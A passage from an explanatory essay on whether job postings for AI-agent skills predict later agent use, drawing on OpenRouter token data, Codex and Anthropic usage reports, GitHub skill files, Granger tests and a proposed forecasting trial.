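|---|---|---|---|
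| January 2025 | 0.3% | 0.01 | 2.2 |
| May 2025 | 15.4% | 1.5 | 9.9 |
| June 2025 | 8.5% | 0.8 | 9.7 |
| September 2025 | 8.5% | 1.8 | 21.4 |
| December 2025 | 21.5% | 5.6 | 26.0 |
| April 2026 | 53.9% | 49.2 | 91.2 |
| September 2026 | 76.8% | 371.1 | 483.3 |

OpenRouter began recording tool calls on 18 January 2025, and the last row covers only 27 days. The share hardly moved between June and September 2025, then rose every month after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. By September 2026, agentic tokens were about 200 times their level a year earlier. OpenRouter's *State of AI* attributes the May 2025 bump largely to one big account. If one customer could roughly double the share for a month, small movements early in the series are weak evidence of a broader trend.

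OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's token use, and its customers are not typical. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the same data, notes that the data leave out enterprise use, self-hosted models and closed internal systems, so a bank that buys its agents directly from Anthropic would not appear. Programming also grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year, so much of the rise in agentic tokens probably reflects programmers changing their tools.

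Token totals are also a poor measure of how many tasks are done. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, the average agent task used about 48,000 tokens and the average coding task 61,000, compared with 9,500 for everything else. Agent and coding tasks together used two-thirds of the tokens, but these averages imply that they made up only about a quarter of the requests. When a user switches from a chatbot to an agent, token use can rise fivefold for the same amount of work. Token totals also don't show how many firms are involved, since a thousand small retailers and one large software company could produce the same total.

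A tool call doesn't necessarily change anything, either. Our retailer's agent calls one tool to look up an order and another to send the money, and only the second changes anything. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks downloads of about 177,000 agent tools and finds that tools that modify something, rather than only reading it, rose from 27% of downloads in January 2025 to 65% in February 2026. This supports the view that agents are doing more than looking things up, although a download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool.

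### Usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can break down agent use by customer group, which isn't possible with OpenRouter's totals. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

| Users of ChatGPT or Codex, June 2026 | Share who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
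|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' staff | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

An agent already accounted for most of the organisations' token use, but fewer than one in five of their people had tried it that month. Job postings can also be measured by volume or by the number of firms, so a forecaster should compare the share of firms posting relevant jobs with the number of organisations using agents, and the share of postings that are for such jobs with the volume of agent use.

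Johnston and colleagues also show why tool calls are an imperfect measure of agent use. In one week of June, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex and 21.9% of those in ChatGPT included a tool call. Counting tool calls would therefore include many chatbot searches and miss about two-fifths of exchanges in Codex, which was designed as an agent.

The paper reports that OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. The company ran training sessions and collected regular feedback during this period. Adopting agents is unusually easy at OpenAI, where staff know the models well and face no limits on use, but the episode shows that a department can switch to agents in a few months through training. Anyone tracking only new job advertisements could easily have missed this change.

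Anthropic's reports come closer to measuring supervision. The *Economic Index* found that 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets customers build Claude into their own software, followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on its chat site. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares the same kind of work on different products. People who produced a blog post in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, typically went back and forth 13 times. The typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. This suggests that nobody directed the intermediate steps, but a person may still have read the post before publishing it.

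Product changes can disrupt these series as badly as new skill lists disrupt counts of postings. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coding work moved from Anthropic's chat site to its API, partly through Claude Code. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) explains that Claude Code splits a job into smaller requests, each with its own task label. The number of recorded tasks can therefore rise without anyone doing more work.

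### Agent instructions on GitHub

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) builds an index of agent use by occupation from public "skill files" on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Skill files are written instructions that configure an agent for a particular job. A file for our retailer might explain when to refund a late parcel.

From 3.8 million public files collected in July 2026, the researchers kept 887,568 that were in English, related to work and detailed enough to classify. A language model then measured how similar each file's description was to each of 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. An occupation's score is

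index = Σ (importance of task × average similarity of that task to all skill files)

where the importance weights for an occupation add up to one. A high score means that people have published many agent instructions resembling the occupation's main tasks. Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041.

The index correlates 0.56 with a measure of what AI can do, 0.47 with a measure of what available software can help with, and only 0.26 with observed use of Claude. Lee and colleagues think people configure an agent only where the technology is dependable, so the files follow capability more closely than casual chatbot use does. Alternatively, the index may be a rough measure of use. It ranks industrial production managers just above database administrators, though the managers seem unlikely to have delegated more work to agents than the administrators have.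 Averaging over every file probably favours tasks described in general business language.

Lee and colleagues suggest that repeated versions of the index could serve as an early indicator. In the retailer's case, the engineer would write the refund instructions after being hired and before the agent went live, so the file would give a shorter but more reliable warning than the job advertisement. However, few retailers would publish their refund rules. The index also covers only one point in time so far, so it can't yet be used to test timing.

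Other GitHub records cover programming alone, and their estimates of how common agents are differ widely. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces of coding agents in 72–76% of recently created projects and 26–33% of older ones. *AgentLogs* (2026) reports that 2.18% of popular projects had adopted GitHub's own platform for running agents. A difference in scope helps explain the gap, since Robbes and colleagues searched for any agent, while nearly all the sessions in *AgentLogs* belong to GitHub's Copilot. A forecast that "most projects will use agents" could therefore be right or badly wrong depending on which record is used to settle it.

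### How to test which series moves first

Suppose a researcher has monthly counts of agent-related postings, p, and of agentic tokens, u. The two series should cover the same months and, if possible, the same industry or country. The researcher first converts each into monthly growth:

Δu(t) = ln u(t) − ln u(t − 1)

Δp(t) = ln p(t) − ln p(t − 1)

Here t is the month and ln is the natural logarithm. For small changes, the result is close to the percentage change divided by 100. This step removes a steady upward trend, which would otherwise dominate the comparison.

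The next step is a cross-correlation, which compares one series with earlier values of the other:

r(k) = correlation between Δu(t) and Δp(t − k)

If k is 6, the formula shows whether fast growth in postings tended to be followed six months later by fast growth in agent use. The researcher repeats the calculation for different values of k, including negative ones. A peak at k = 6 would suggest that postings lead agent use by six months, a peak at zero that the two move together, and a peak at k = −6 that postings follow use by six months.

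A cross-correlation can still mislead, because agent use has momentum of its own. If use grew quickly last month, it may grow quickly this month whatever employers advertise. Economists therefore use a Granger test, which asks whether past postings improve a forecast that already includes past use. *Automated Knowledge Graph Learning in Industrial Processes* (2024) sets out the usual procedure, which compares two models:

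without postings: Δu(t) = a + Σ bᵢ Δu(t − i) + error

with postings: Δu(t) = a + Σ bᵢ Δu(t − i) + Σ cᵢ Δp(t − i) + error

Both sums run over the previous m months. The first model predicts this month's growth in use from past growth in use alone, and the second adds past growth in postings. If postings contain no extra information, all the c's should be close to zero. The test statistic is

F = [(E₀ − E₁) ÷ m] ÷ [E₁ ÷ (n − 2m − 1)]

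where E₀ is the sum of squared errors without postings, E₁ is the sum with them, and n is the number of months the model tries to explain. The top is the reduction in error for each posting term added. The bottom is the error that remains, divided by the number of observations left over after estimating the model. A large F means that the improvement is probably too big to be luck.

The researcher should then swap the two series and test whether past use predicts postings. In an example from *grangersearch* (2026), a software package for such tests, employment helped to predict unemployment at all eight lag lengths tried, but not the reverse. Results for agents are unlikely to be as clear. The package can also search several lag lengths and report the strongest result, which raises the risk of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, twelve independent tests would produce at least one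 false positive 46% of the time if no real relationship existed, so the researcher should choose the lag before looking at the data.

A fair test of postings would also allow for publication delays, as *Can Google searches help nowcast and forecast unemployment rates* (2014) did when it tested whether searches for job-related terms improve estimates of current unemployment. Official unemployment figures arrived about three months late, so the paper's model used unemployment data from at least three months earlier but included searches up to the present month.

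Passing a Granger test would not prove that hiring causes agent use. *Position* (2026) points out that labour shortages and changing demand can lead firms to invest in AI, and that AI also changes the demand for labour. The retailer's budget decision in January leads to both the advertisement and the agent. A better model, with a longer time horizon, might raise agent use within days and postings some months later. Hiring data can still predict agent use without causing it, but the relationship may break down when the common cause changes.

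### What the public numbers can show

The obvious comparison is between existing figures from Lightcast and OpenRouter. Lightcast found that the share of US postings with agentic skills rose about 3.8-fold, from 0.06% in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025. OpenRouter's agentic tokens rose several hundredfold, from 0.01 trillion in January 2025 to 5.6 trillion in December, but the January figure is too small and too heavily rounded to give an exact multiple. From February, the first full month, to December, the increase was about 140-fold.

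These figures don't establish that use grew faster than hiring or that it grew first. The postings figure is a change between two yearly averages, while the token figure is a change within one year. The token series has no 2024 average because recording started in 2025. Even a perfect annual figure for use would not establish which came first, as the two invented paths for postings below show. Both produce Lightcast's 0.23% for 2025, assuming the same total number of postings each quarter.

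| Quarter of 2025 | Agentic postings if they jumped early | Agentic postings if they jumped late | Actual agentic share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.23% | 0.06% | 2.2% |
| Second | 0.23% | 0.06% | 10.5% |
| Third | 0.23% | 0.06% | 8.5% |
| Fourth | 0.23% | 0.74% | 14.7% |
| **Whole year** | **0.23%** | **0.23%** | **11.2%** |

The annual share is compatible with postings leading, coinciding with or lagging agent use. Employers may have advertised for agent skills months before agent use took off in the autumn (the early path) or waited until it was already rising (the late path).

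Monthly postings would help only if the researcher also removed the trend. If agent-related postings grew by exactly 10% every month, roughly the average rate in SEEK's Australian data, the correlation between their logarithm and the logarithm of OpenRouter's agentic tokens from February 2025 to September 2026 would be 0.98. It would still be 0.98 if the postings were shifted six months earlier, six months later, or two years later, because the logarithm of a series that grows at a constant rate is a straight line, and shifting the line doesn't change its slope. A researcher who tested only the six-month lead could therefore mistake postings for an almost perfect leading indicator.

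Converting the series to growth rates shows that the invented postings grow by the same amount every month, so they have no variation to compare with the faster and slower months of token growth. Real postings do speed up and slow down, and only those changes can provide evidence of which series moves first.

The token series is also too short, with only 19 monthly growth rates from February 2025 to September 2026. A Granger test with six lags loses the first six and leaves 13 months to explain, but the model with postings has 13 coefficients to estimate. It would fit the data perfectly even if the postings were random numbers, and the F formula would divide by zero. With three lags, the F statistic can be calculated, but there are only nine more observations than coefficients, which is hardly enough to support a conclusion. A three-lag test would also miss a lead as long as the retailer's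 twelve months. A researcher would have to wait until early 2029 to run a twelve-lag test with even ten more observations than coefficients.

### Industries and firms instead of national totals

Splitting the data by industry would add evidence without the wait. Twenty industries observed for 19 months give 380 growth rates. More importantly, researchers could compare industries within the same month. If insurers' postings rose and builders' did not, they could check whether insurers' agent use later rose by more. A new model or price cut that affected all industries equally couldn't explain that difference, but one that helped some industries more than others might.

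Levels of AI use would still be misleading, because the same industries tend to stay ahead. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.89 between the share of firms using AI in each US sector in 2017 and the share in 2025–26. A forecaster could have done very well by assuming in 2017, long before any employer asked for "AI agents", that the sector ranking would persist. Job postings have to predict AI use better than that assumption does.

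Gan also compared AI-specialist staff in 2016 with later adoption. The correlation was 0.57 across 45 industries but only 0.21 among industries within the same sector. The staffing data cover employees rather than job postings, and government statisticians had suppressed many of the small numbers. Even so, the correlations suggest that AI staffing mostly identifies broad sectors, such as information, that everyone expects to adopt AI early, and is much less useful for predicting which industry within a sector will adopt it next.

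Firm-level data would be better still, because a researcher could compare the date of a firm's first specific posting with the date its agent started work, without relying on national totals. Suppliers have the start dates but don't publish them by customer. Counts of agent-related postings would be safer than shares. If agents lead a firm to advertise fewer other jobs, the agent-related share of its postings rises even when it wants no more agent builders, and use would wrongly appear to predict demand for agent skills.

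No published study seems to have tested whether postings for agent skills precede agent use. The closest result, from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, concerns the reverse order. Companies whose share prices moved with agent use later advertised fewer jobs. That result covers total postings, so postings for people who build agents could still have preceded the use. The study's data might help test this, since they include the full text of the advertisements.

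### Designing a fair forecasting trial

A statistical test uses past data, so researchers can adjust it until they get a result they like. In a forecasting trial, they avoid this by fixing every rule before the outcomes exist. A trial for refund agents might use the following rules.

| Part of the trial | Rule fixed at the start |
|---|---|
| Signal | A firm's first posting for someone to build, connect or monitor an agent that handles its own refunds |
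| Exclusions | Consultancies, agent suppliers and firms whose agent is already live |
| Event | The agent completes at least 20% of refunds without individual approval for three months in a row |
| Event date | The first day of those three months |
| Time limit | The event date falls within 12 months of the posting |
| Comparison group | Firms of similar size and industry with no such posting |
| Evidence | System logs, checked by someone who hasn't seen the postings |

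The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but setting it in advance is better than choosing a more sensible one afterwards. The threshold excludes small demonstrations, such as an agent that handles a dozen refunds. The three-month requirement excludes an agent that the retailer switches off after a bad week.

The forecaster also needs to save the advertisements as they appear, because Lightcast later retags them. Using the retagged version would introduce what *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) calls "look ahead" bias.

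The next step is a baseline forecast that ignores postings. It could use the firm's size, industry, current use of AI and stated plans. A simple baseline is often good. *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) notes that models which predict a series from its previous value are "tough to beat".

Suppose the trial follows 100 firms with the posting and 100 without. The baseline forecast is a 25% chance that any given firm deploys within the year. The forecaster who uses postings gives 40% to firms with the posting and 10% to the rest. The results below are invented.

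| Group | Deployed in time | Did not | Baseline forecast | Forecast with postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | 35 (hits) | 65 (false alarms) | 25% | 40% |
| No posting | 15 (missed launches) | 85 | 25% | 10% |

The hit rate is 35%, more than twice the rate of deployment among firms without a posting. But the signal missed 15 of the 50 launches, and nearly two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms. To combine all this in one number, forecasters often use the Brier score:

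Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the firm deployed and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. The baseline scores 0.1875 and the forecast with postings scores 0.18, an improvement of only 4%. Postings more than doubled the chance of deployment in this example but left most of the uncertainty about any one firm. They might be useful to an investor choosing among a hundred firms, but would make little difference to someone predicting one employer's plans.

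The weaker the signal, the more firms the trial needs. If 50% of the firms with postings deploy and 10% of the others do, about 20 firms in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the figures are 50% and 40%, the trial needs almost 400 in each group. A small trial that finds no difference would therefore rule out a strong signal but not a weak one.

The same trial could include monthly forecasts of total agent use. *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (2019) scored forecasts of job advertisements with a sliding window, in which the forecaster repeatedly predicts the next stretch of data and then moves forward. Its error measure is

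error = average of 200 × |forecast − actual| ÷ (|forecast| + |actual|)

The measure gives a 100% error to a forecast that is three times too high or three times too low. That suits a series like agentic tokens, which can double in a month or two. A sliding window would also suit the firm trial. A new group of firms could enter every quarter, which would show whether lead times shrink as agents become easier to install.

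Deployment dates would be the hardest data to get. Most firms won't let an outsider read their logs, but AI suppliers already hold many of the relevant records. Anthropic has linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their use of Claude through a system designed to protect privacy. A similar system could match business customers to their job advertisements and release only aggregate results: how many firms advertised first, how many deployed first, and how many months separated the two.
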